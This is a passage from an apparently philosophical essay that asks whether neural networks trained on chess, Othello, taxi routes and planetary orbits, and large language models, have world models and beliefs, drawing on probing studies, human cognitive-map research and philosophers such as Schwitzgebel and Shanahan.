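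The network had also learned about the players' skill. A probe trained on its activations could classify White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 69 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the difference to the network's activations made it play better, and subtracting it made it play much worse.

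The improvement was greatest when each game began with 20 random moves, with the network's win rate rising from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like the work of poor players, so the network predicted that more poor moves would follow. If so, we can't infer from a bad move that the network had misjudged the position. The mother who let her son win also made a bad move without having a false belief, but she had a reason to lose, while the network was predicting what players of a certain strength would do.

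This makes the intentional stance harder to apply. Someone who assumes the network is trying to win will misread many of its moves, and will do better to treat it as trying to guess the next move in a game record.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

A network that makes legal moves in ordinary games may still fail in unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if it never makes an illegal move after any legal sequence. They trained 24 chess networks and built opponents to test them. The most effective opponent picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

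None of the networks was sound, although the best made legal moves up to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. One network, trained on ten million random games, chose moves for both sides while the researchers corrected only White's illegal moves. It made an illegal move as Black in 17 per cent of these games, and in 97 per cent of games against the hostile opponent.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much better, since the same opponent caught it in fewer than 40 per cent of games. But when each game began with 30 random moves by each side, the opponent caught it in 86 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had seemed reliable because its own good moves kept the game close to the positions it had trained on.

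This is a severe test, because one illegal move in a long game counts as failure. A strong player playing blindfold may also lose track of a bishop after 40 moves, and we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about the position. Another finding is harder to match in people. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the networks became extremely unreliable as soon as a game went past that length. A person who had never played more than 150 moves would still know how a knight moves in a longer game.

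Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the board a probe can read has much influence on the move a network chooses. One of their opponents played the moves that made the probe misread the board most badly. If the network relied on that board, this should have produced many illegal moves. But against the network trained on ten million random games, this opponent caused fewer illegal moves than one that moved at random. When this network made an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe had read. The network had the right information but didn't use it in choosing the move, much as Leela's network found a sacrifice and then chose another move.

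They also compared the small changes in activations that would most affect the probe's reading with those that would most affect the next move. These two sets of changes were almost completely unrelated, even in networks trained to predict the board and the move together.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer. After that layer, the network only turns its activations into probabilities for what comes next, so it can no longer use a board to work out which moves are legal. Karvonen's network learned from the same collection of human games, and removing a piece from its activations did change its moves. So the board that a probe finds in the last layer may be a leftover, like the late counts in Huang and Chang's image network, while a board in earlier layers helps determine the move. But the illegal moves show that even a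 correct board doesn't always determine what the network does.

### A patchwork of rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that Othello-GPT seems to work out the board by combining many rules that each apply to a small part of it. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, and later layers then correct the result. Other units respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because some moves, such as corners, can't be legal at the very start of a game.

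Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to translate each unit into a short rule about the board, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". They succeeded with 913 of the 2,048 units they examined in one layer. For each square, they then picked one pattern that makes a move there legal and switched off the units that detect it. For most squares, this nearly eliminated the move's probability in about 8 per cent of positions with that pattern, but in fewer than 1 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The units therefore do roughly what the rules describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

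Nanda and colleagues found signs of such alternatives. From about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT sometimes computes the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. This happens more often towards the end of the game, when a greater share of the empty squares are legal moves and a cruder method may be enough. Changing the internal board at this stage still changed the model's predictions, so it was still using the board at least partly. The model also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent near the end of the game.

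Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often have real but "fractured" understanding. Their internal models track regularities and support good predictions, but consist of many pieces that each work in a limited area. Othello-GPT seems to fit this description well.

A network that relies on many separate rules can still represent a board. A chess master relies on thousands of separate chunks, and we still say she has beliefs about the position. One commenter on Lin and colleagues' findings pointed out that a program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If it did them all at once, as a network does, we might not recognise the general method behind them.

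Another commenter explained why Othello-GPT could hardly use the method that seems natural to people, which is to remember the last position and change a few discs after each move. The network completes its board only in its later layers, and its early layers can't access what the later layers computed for previous moves. It therefore has to rebuild the board after every move, using partly finished results.

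More worryingly, a network might fail to recognise the same board when it arises from different moves. Cao and colleagues describe earlier research that found this fault in a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. It would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same position. A version trained on random games, which contain a much wider variety of positions, didn't have this fault.

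### One list of moves, two boards

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. One pair of games was ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move changes only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but produce different boards, so someone who knows only the moves may not know which board they produced.

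The best prediction then depends on how likely each game is. Suppose the two are equally likely, and Othello allows ten moves while the variant allows eight. A move that is legal in both should get a probability of

0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.1125,

while a move that is legal only in Othello should get 0.05. The networks came close to the best possible predictions.

The network stores most of the board in a form common to both games, rather than keeping two separate models, and adds information about the squares where the two boards are likely to differ. Chawla and colleagues could change a square in one game using a probe trained on the other, nearly as well as with a probe trained on the right game. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers largely controls which rules the network applies. By changing these components' activations, the researchers could almost eliminate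 moves that were legal only in Othello, or make them more common.

The network behaved differently when the second game was less like Othello. In this game, trapped discs left the board and players followed a different rule for where they could move. Lists that were legal in both games became extremely rare after about ten moves. When the researchers gave the network such a list, it represented the Othello board accurately, but a probe for the other game's board was correct on only 67 per cent of squares, so the network had in effect treated the list as a game of Othello.

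In another experiment, the two games had the same rules, but one used scrambled names for the squares. A single rotation almost exactly aligned the lists of numbers that stood for the squares in the two games, though the lists had looked unrelated. Applying a similar rotation to the network's activations for one game let it predict the right moves in the other, so what it had learned about the board didn't depend on the squares' names.

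These results make it harder to dismiss the decoded board as a by-product, at least in Othello. They also complicate any claim about belief, because when both games are possible, the network can carry information about two boards that can't both be correct, and its prediction gives weight to both. A person might express this as "It's black if they're playing Othello", which is closer to the poker program's probabilities than to a belief that the disc is black.

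### Representing a square and believing that it is black

Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have proposed for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, affect what the system does, play a part in something like ordinary reasoning, belong to a structure that mirrors the world, and result from a process of selection. They think there is a strong case that language models in general meet all five, and Othello-GPT is one of their main examples.

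The evidence is best for information and causal effect. Simple probes can read nearly the whole board from the network's internal states, and changing one square in that representation changes the network's predictions to fit. The case for selection is also good, because training kept the states that track the board for their help in predicting moves, much as learning gave a function to the state in Dretske's rat. Training differs from evolution in that it adjusts weights directly towards fewer errors instead of depending on random mutations, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

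The random games have a board for the network to represent, even though a computer generated them and nobody put down any discs. Two people can play Othello just by calling out their moves, and if they disagree about who owns D5, at least one of them is wrong. The network is wrong in the same way when the rule about A4 marks a disc as "yours" that is really "mine", until a later layer corrects it.

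Some evidence suggests a matching structure. Li and colleagues plotted the numbers their probes had learned for each square and joined neighbouring squares. The result somewhat resembled a grid, but a network with random weights also produced a jumbled grid. The experiment with scrambled names is more convincing, because the same arrangement appeared under two sets of names.

Use in reasoning is the condition the network least clearly meets. An Othello player can reason that if F4 is mine, F5 is yours and F6 is empty, then I can move to F6. The network's predictions follow this pattern, even on impossible boards. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello are somewhat like a grammar, so a network could learn them without learning how causes work in the physical world. They also suggest that if the network relies on thousands of separate rules, its behaviour may look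 less psychological.

These results are enough to say that Othello-GPT represents the board. I would say the same of Karvonen's chess network in ordinary games, but I am less confident about unusual ones.

Saying that Othello-GPT believes D5 is black is a further step. One small problem is that the network stores something closer to "D5 belongs to the player who moves next". Nobody has found a place where it combines this with whose turn it is and represents the disc as black. Li and colleagues' more complex probes could recover the colour, but the probes may have combined the two facts themselves. We could avoid this problem by ascribing the belief that D5 belongs to the next player instead.

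The larger problem is that the network does so little with the information. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that almost every theory of belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations. Othello-GPT only produces a probability for each square. It can't use its board to count the discs or say who is winning. A representationalist will find very little reasoning that could draw on the board. A dispositionalist will find few of the dispositions typical of belief and, as far as anyone can tell, none of the feelings.

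An interpretationist has more grounds for ascribing a belief. After the researchers change D5, we can predict the network's output by supposing that it thinks D5 has changed sides and wants to continue the list with a legal move. The unchanged list would lead us to expect different moves. So ascribing the false belief lets us make a prediction we couldn't have made from the network's input alone, although someone who knew about the change to the activations could make the same prediction by working out the legal moves on the altered board. The desire we have to ascribe is minimal. Beyond producing its output, the network does nothing to bring about a legal continuation, and it can't switch from one way of doing so to another.

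Cao and colleagues found that illegal moves leave detectable traces in Othello-GPT's activations, and that probes can distinguish a move to an occupied square from a move that traps no opposing discs. But after an illegal move, the network can only predict the next move. A person listening to a game from the next room has more options when a player names a square she thinks is already full. She may decide that she misheard an earlier move, accuse the player of cheating, or go and look at the board.

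## A network trained on taxi rides and a person who knows the city

London taxi drivers often train for four years to get a licence and must learn more than 25,000 streets, according to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what a network can learn about Manhattan from lists of turns alone.

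Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections, and generated three sets of routes. The first set contained the shortest routes, the second contained routes that would be quickest if traffic slowed some streets, and the third contained random routes. They wrote each route as a list that gave the starting intersection and the destination, followed by directions such as "north, north-west, east". They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in a list.

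The networks seemed to learn the city well. The turn they rated most probable was legal nearly every time. When the network trained on shortest paths was given pairs of intersections that were not in its training data, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. Probes could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations of each of the three networks more than 90 per cent of the time.

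### Legal turns and impossible streets

A high rate of legal moves may show very little. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal because the columns are hardly ever full.

They therefore devised two tests that use longer series of turns. The compression test uses two taxis that have the same destination and reach the same corner by different routes. Any series of turns that is legal for one is legal for the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same series for both. The distinction test uses taxis at different corners or with different destinations. Some series of turns will be legal for only one of the taxis, and the network should identify them.

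The network trained on random routes did almost perfectly on the distinction test but passed the compression test only half the time. The other two did badly on both. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours, replacing some of a network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones:

| Training routes | Compression score | Rides completed with no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
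|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, allowing for traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map that fit 6,400 routes produced by the network trained on random routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added new ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether the network could have learned a good map and just made occasional errors, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the true street map.

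### Losing one's place on a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the average for all intersections. Using the resulting patterns, they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

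To test whether the network used the patterns, the researchers picked two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. When the taxi reached one of them, they subtracted its pattern from the activations and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the second intersection. When they used the patterns of random intersections instead, it chose that turn in only 8 per cent. The network had also learned how the streets connect. When the researchers added an intersection's pattern and then gave the network a move, the pattern that grew most was usually that of the correct next intersection.

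The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a part of its activations that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant places.

They argue that the network goes wrong because it loses track of where it is. It has to fit patterns for about 4,500 intersections into 1,600 activations, so the patterns overlap, and strengthening one also slightly strengthens others. Normally the right pattern is by far the strongest. But when a taxi has made 60 moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the right pattern weakens and a wrong one can become stronger. Many of these mistakes are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. The network can also recover by using its record of recent positions.

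Losing its place would also explain the network's compression failures. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network identified that intersection correctly both times in every pair, but it still failed the test on 94 pairs because it got lost later, during the continuation. Losing its place would also explain why random errors produced a better map than the network did. A lost driver's errors aren't random, because he may make several turns in a row that would be right somewhere else.

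To check their explanation, the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move. The share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. So losing track of its location explains a good part of the network's errors, though not all of them.

Kramnik's reading of AlphaZero's games agreed with what the probes found, but the map drawn from the taxi network's behaviour looks quite different from the map found inside it. An interpretationist can still say that the network knows the streets but sometimes loses its place. This fits its behaviour better than saying that it believes in flyovers, because it also predicts when the network will go wrong.

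The errors are useful evidence about belief because they include clear cases of misrepresentation, which were hard to find in KataGo. In about a quarter of the illegal turns on ordinary test rides, the pattern for a wrong intersection was the strongest, and removing it made the illegal turn much less likely. The network represented the taxi as being somewhere it wasn't, and acted accordingly. In a further 29 per cent, the signal for the taxi's position had almost broken down, so it is more natural to say the network had no definite view of where the taxi was. People can also mistake one corner for another or be lost.

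This defence applies only to the network trained on random routes. When Beckmann and colleagues used the same methods on the other two networks, they could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar difference in small grids. A network trained on random exploration developed something like map coordinates, while networks trained to reach goals kept relying on the list of directions. Perhaps a network learns more from random routes because they pass through the same corner from many directions and on the way to many places.

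Changing the training method can also help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item in the list. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a network trained this way lost its place about half as often as a similar one without the extra training, but it completed only slightly more of the detour rides (78.5 per cent against 77.5).

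### From planets to forces

Someone who has learned a city by driving can answer questions that never came up on the road, such as whether the station is north of the park. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks can carry over what they have learned in this way. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they gave it some examples of a new task, which was to state the force on a planet. By Newton's law this is

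*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. A network that already kept track of masses and distances should have picked this up quickly. Instead its answers were poor. When the researchers looked for formulas that fitted its answers in five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's.

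They ran a similar test with Othello. They assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different lists of moves that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). The trained networks were also more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Probes had found a nearly perfect board inside Othello-GPT, so a network may contain an accurate board but be unable to use it easily when learning something new.

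Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure with planets on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The symbols didn't show which intervals were next to each other, and the network learned this only roughly, so it couldn't work out distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer ordinary numbers instead and added noise to its training data. It learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton's theory does.

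The planet test was also demanding. Kepler would have failed it, because he predicted orbits without knowing the law of gravity, yet he certainly had beliefs about planets. The Othello results are more worrying, because the networks that did badly on the random labels also tended to do badly at learning to identify which colour had more discs, which a child who can follow the game could do at once.

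### Cognitive maps

The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that even rats learn more than a series of turns. In a maze he had built with C. H. Honzik, three paths of different lengths led to food, and the two shorter ones joined before the end. After the experimenters blocked the shared stretch, rats that met the block on the shortest path usually went back and took the longest path instead of the middle one, which would have led them to the same block. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reproduces this behaviour in simulated animals.

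Tolman said that the rats had a "cognitive map". Neuroscientists later found cells that could help form such a map. Place cells, in a part of the brain called the hippocampus, become active when an animal is in a particular place. Grid cells, in a neighbouring region, become active at regularly spaced points as the animal moves. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes bursts of brain activity that trace a possible path ahead of a moving animal, which researchers have linked to planning.

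People can also find their way around an obstacle by a path they have never used. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let people explore a new environment freely and then asked them to find things in it. The most common routes and detours were ones people had not taken while exploring.

But people's mental maps are not very accurate. People tend to remember junctions as right angles, and they may judge that a dull street is closer to a famous square than the square is to the street. When they point towards places they can't see, they are typically off by at least 20 degrees and sometimes by as much as 100.

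### A maze with wormholes

Warren, Rothman and colleagues, in *Wormholes in virtual space*, tested whether people have a consistent map. Their participants wore headsets and walked through a virtual hedge maze containing eight objects, including a cactus and a bookcase. For some of them, the maze had two "wormholes". Anyone who walked through one instantly moved to another corridor, 6 or 10 metres away, and the maze turned 90 degrees around them. The views at the two ends matched, so the change was invisible, and in the real room the participants kept walking.

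No such maze could exist, but people learned it about as easily as an ordinary one. They took the short routes through the wormholes on 84 per cent of the trials where these would help. Then the researchers tested shortcuts. A person walked to the bookcase, the hedges vanished, and she had to walk straight to where she thought the cactus was. On trials like this, people who had learned the ordinary maze were off by 4 degrees on average. Those who had learned the wormhole maze were off by 37 degrees, towards where the cactus would be for someone who had come through the wormhole. Yet they could all walk from the starting point to the cactus without a mistake, so in effect they placed it in two spots six metres apart.

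None of them reported anything odd about the maze. In a second experiment with 11 people, one mentioned "wrinkles". Warren and colleagues think that people learn a network of places and paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction, and never combine these into one consistent map. They suggest that people miss the wormholes because, although they roughly track how far they have walked and turned, they correct their sense of position when they see something familiar. Someone who comes out of a wormhole and sees the cactus thinks "there's the cactus again" and loses the evidence that something was wrong.

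Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, reanalysed the data and showed that a single flat but badly distorted map could explain them equally well. They found this map by moving the places until its lengths and angles differed as little as possible from those people would have experienced. Such a map puts the cactus in a single, incorrect place.

McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, found that people can also represent an impossible place as a possible one. Thirty-two people explored two virtual rooms that overlapped in the middle because they were too big for the space they shared. Nobody commented on the overlap, and the maps they made afterwards showed two ordinary rooms side by side. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, suggest that the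 same person may have both a map and a looser network of routes, and use whichever suits the task.

A map drawn from the wormhole group's shortcuts might look as strange as the one Vafa and colleagues drew from the taxi routes, but it would be wrong to conclude that these people had no beliefs about where the cactus was. The network learned a real city and these people learned an impossible maze, but people also remember real places inconsistently. David Lewis, for example, took a street and a railway to be both parallel and at right angles. So a consistent map can't be what separates a person who knows a city from a network trained on its taxi rides.

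### After a wrong turn

They differ more in how they can respond to mistakes. Suppose a driver turns right expecting a park and finds a supermarket. She can tell she has made a mistake, and she can read the street sign, ask someone, or drive on until she recognises a church. The network gets no information about its surroundings beyond the directions in its list. If it turns into a street that doesn't exist, it meets no wall or landmark that would reveal the mistake. It may recover from a small error by using its record of recent positions, but not if that record is also wrong.

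Much of this is due to the network's input. A fairer comparison would be with a blindfolded passenger who hears the driver call out each turn, and after 60 turns most passengers would be lost. The network has an advantage here, because its list gives exact compass directions. But people who walk also feel how far they have gone and how sharply they have turned. According to Warren and colleagues, people who have learned an environment only by sight can find routes and detours through it, but their shortcuts are barely better than chance. Those who have walked through it do better.

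Even with better input, the network would still differ from a driver. In the detour tests, the researchers replaced the network's turn with another legal one, without closing any streets. A driver who finds a bridge closed will remember it on the way home and may warn her colleagues. Nobody can tell the network that a bridge is closed, and its weights no longer change, so it may send another taxi the same way tomorrow.

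A driver can also use her knowledge of the city for much more than driving. She can tell a passenger that walking would be quicker, or choose a flat halfway between her work and her mother's house. The network's patterns contain enough information to work out the latitude and longitude of most intersections, but Beckmann and colleagues didn't show that it uses those coordinates, and its only output is the next direction or a signal to stop. The network represents where the taxi is, sometimes falsely, but it can do far less with that representation than a person can with a belief about where she is.

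The participants in Warren and colleagues' study had practised only walking to the objects. When the researchers asked some of them to draw the maze with wormholes, they did so willingly. None of the paths they drew crossed, although any correct drawing of that maze on flat paper must have crossing paths.

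## Language models whose choices can be predicted from a degree of belief

The taxi network could only choose directions, but a chatbot that reads about a patient can estimate the risk of a disease, recommend a test, or turn down a bet on the result. If it has a belief about the patient, these answers should be consistent, and a few of them should be enough to predict the others. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

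The researchers gave nine language models three kinds of problems. In the first, a model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly work against the rest, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. The transcript included only what one of the innocent players could see. In the third, it read the materials of a social-science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

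There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model received 16 differently worded requests about every case. For the kidney patients, three requests asked how likely the disease was, and the model had to answer one with a number, one with a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and one by picking a range. A fourth asked whether to screen the patient. The other 12 told the model when to act, in one of three ways. Some gave a minimum probability for screening, such as a third. Some offered a bet, such as one that would win two points if the patient had the disease and lose one otherwise. The rest told the model to assume, for example, that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one.

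Anyone who wants the best average result would make the same choice under all three of these instructions. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. Other versions of the three instructions use thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a model has one hidden number for each case, *z*, which lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for all 16 answers. They interpret it as a credence, or degree of belief. The supposition would be empty if the number could affect the answers in any way at all, because the digits of a single number could simply list the 16 answers in code. So they required that a higher credence always make the model more likely to act, and they used a very simple formula:

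logit *P*(act) = *α* + *β* × (logit *z* − logit *τ*).

Here logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *τ* is the threshold that the request implies. The slope *β* measures how sharply the model's choice depends on whether its credence is above the threshold. The offset *α* is the model's general tendency to act or not act.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the patient is ill, the threshold is one third, the slope is 2 and the offset is 0. The logit of 0.6 is about 0.41 and the logit of one third is about −0.69, so the difference is 1.10. Doubling it gives 2.20, which is the logit of 0.9. The model will therefore recommend screening nine times in ten. With the same threshold and other slopes, the chances are:

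| Credence | Slope 0.5 | Slope 2 | Slope 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |

A model with a slope of 10 follows its instructions almost exactly, while the choices of a model with a slope of 0.5 depend only weakly on its degree of belief about the patient.

For their main test, Smolin and Wilder let each request have its own slope and offset, and fitted these on some of the cases. For new cases, they calculated *z* from the model's three statements about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred the statements from the decisions. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that the model had answered differently and counted how often the prediction put them in the right order. Guessing would be right half the time. For the most capable models, the predictions were right roughly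 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The predictions hardly improved with two hidden numbers for each case instead of one, or when the answers could depend on *z* in a more complicated way. For the best models, the answer to a request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

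In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the formula to predict answers to kinds of request it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three ways of giving instructions, or to two of the three subjects, such as kidney disease and Werewolf, and predicted answers for the third. They also tested it on requests where both the way of giving instructions and the subject were new. The predictions for the most capable models remained very good, ordering nearly all pairs correctly and accounting for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The predictions for weaker models were clearly worse than before.

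The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about probability. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. It doesn't show that the weaker models lacked a credence, because someone who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely may also refuse a favourable bet on it if she dislikes losing money. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but that they don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

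### Coherent answers and belief

Interpretationists have good reason to count this as belief. An observer who ascribes a credence to a model can predict how it will answer a kind of request she has never seen it answer, whereas ascribing beliefs to Dennett's lectern gave no new predictions. The models also seem to meet Bennett's unity condition. Accepting a bet, voting to eliminate a player and recommending a blood test have little in common except that each makes sense for someone who thinks a certain thing is likely enough.

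Other philosophers may want more than predictable choices before they attribute a belief. A clinic could write a short program that works out each patient's risk from a table and compares it with whatever threshold the doctor types in. The patient's risk would perfectly predict all of the program's answers about that patient. We might say that the program believes the patient is probably healthy, as McCarthy said that his thermostat believed the room was too cold, but we could predict its answers just as well by reading the table. Nobody has a table like that for a large language model, but the example shows that a very simple program can give consistent answers.

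Smolin and Wilder's requests also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. A model had no stored opinion about a patient it had never read about, and may have worked out a probability afresh each time. This needn't count against belief, since a doctor also has to work out an opinion about a new patient. But the doctor then remembers that opinion, whereas the model had to start again for each of the 16 requests.

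Each request covered only one event, so a model that gave a probability of 0.6 both to the patient's being ill and to the patient's being well could have passed. This matters because *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models could not report credences that satisfied the basic rules of probability. The paper also mentions a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that nobody should ascribe a belief to a language model from a single statement. They would ask whether the belief is accurate, coherent and uniform, and whether the model uses it. Smolin and Wilder's evidence is mostly about coherence and use. A model could be predictable in their sense without being accurate, for example if it suspected the wrong player in every game of Werewolf.

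They don't claim to have settled whether the models believe anything. They write that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that they do. They also leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of inner state. They tested only isolated decisions, none of which had consequences the model had to deal with afterwards.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) instead distinguishes between mental states by how much they require of whatever has them. Knowledge, belief and desire don't require much, and the paper takes the fact that people ordinarily ascribe them to chatbots as some reason to think that chatbots have them, although other evidence could outweigh it. Consciousness seems to require more, so the paper recommends greater caution about ascribing it.

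### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel can't accept that division as it stands, because he counts feelings such as surprise as part of believing. But he expects that we will want a word for what such systems have, and in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* he proposes "belief*", which is belief without any commitment to consciousness.

Under his conditions, for example, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked and relies on this when it answers other questions, such as which city a new ambassador to France should move to. It should also rarely deny that Paris is the capital, say it doesn't know, or deny something that obviously follows. When this fact and others it believes* together imply a conclusion that matters to what it is writing, it should usually draw that conclusion. This behavior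 should stay fairly stable unless the model receives evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models met these conditions only for common knowledge. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly answered cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5's preference between waffles and eggs varied. Both models are now old, and Smolin and Wilder's comparison suggests that more capable ones are more consistent, though a model that is consistent about kidney disease may still be inconsistent about breakfast preferences. Schwitzgebel doesn't think belief* begins at an exact point; an ascription only has to be good enough for its purpose.

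He expects robots to make the word hard to avoid. A robot that assists a nurse goes to the second drawer for a patient's pills. If someone has secretly moved them, it goes to the same drawer, finds it empty, and asks whether anybody has taken them. We would naturally say that the robot thought the pills were there. Psychologists give children a similar test with a moved toy, except that here the robot itself is mistaken.

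Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon drop the asterisk and use "believe" to mean what "believe*" means now. As he uses "believe" today, a robot with no conscious experience is at best an in-between case. Once the meaning changes, he says, we will need another word to ask the question about consciousness.

### A text predictor and the system around it

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against using words such as "believes" too freely. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says, "I think it's Burundi." Because Bob is often wrong about such things, she asks a chatbot the same question and gets the same answer. It is natural for her to say that both of them knew.

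Shanahan thinks it is harmless to say, as a manner of speaking, that a chatbot knows or believes things, but that this hides a large difference between chatbots and people. The language model inside the chatbot only works out which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. He accepts that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

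This argument moves too quickly from what a network is trained to do to what happens inside it. Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict what came next, and it came to represent a board it had never seen. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues more generally that representing the world can be a good way to predict text. A network will continue a physics textbook better if it has picked up some physics.

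Shanahan's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that nothing can have beliefs about our world unless it can correct them using evidence from that world. A person who is unsure about Burundi can look at a map, ask a friend or go there. A bare language model has only the text it receives. Davidson similarly requires that a believer be able to discover that she was wrong, but Shanahan applies his requirement to whole systems and allows that some may come closer to meeting it than others.

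In Shanahan's view, a system comes closer to having beliefs if it can check its answers against a reliable website or can see, although one trained on pictures may say "dog" because the picture contains a kennel. He also discusses a robot whose language model suggested steps for cleaning up a spill, such as finding a sponge, while a separate part used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. He would still hesitate to say that this robot really understood the situation, because it had learned language from text alone and could do only a few simple things with it. He never claims that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs.

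### Dispositions to act

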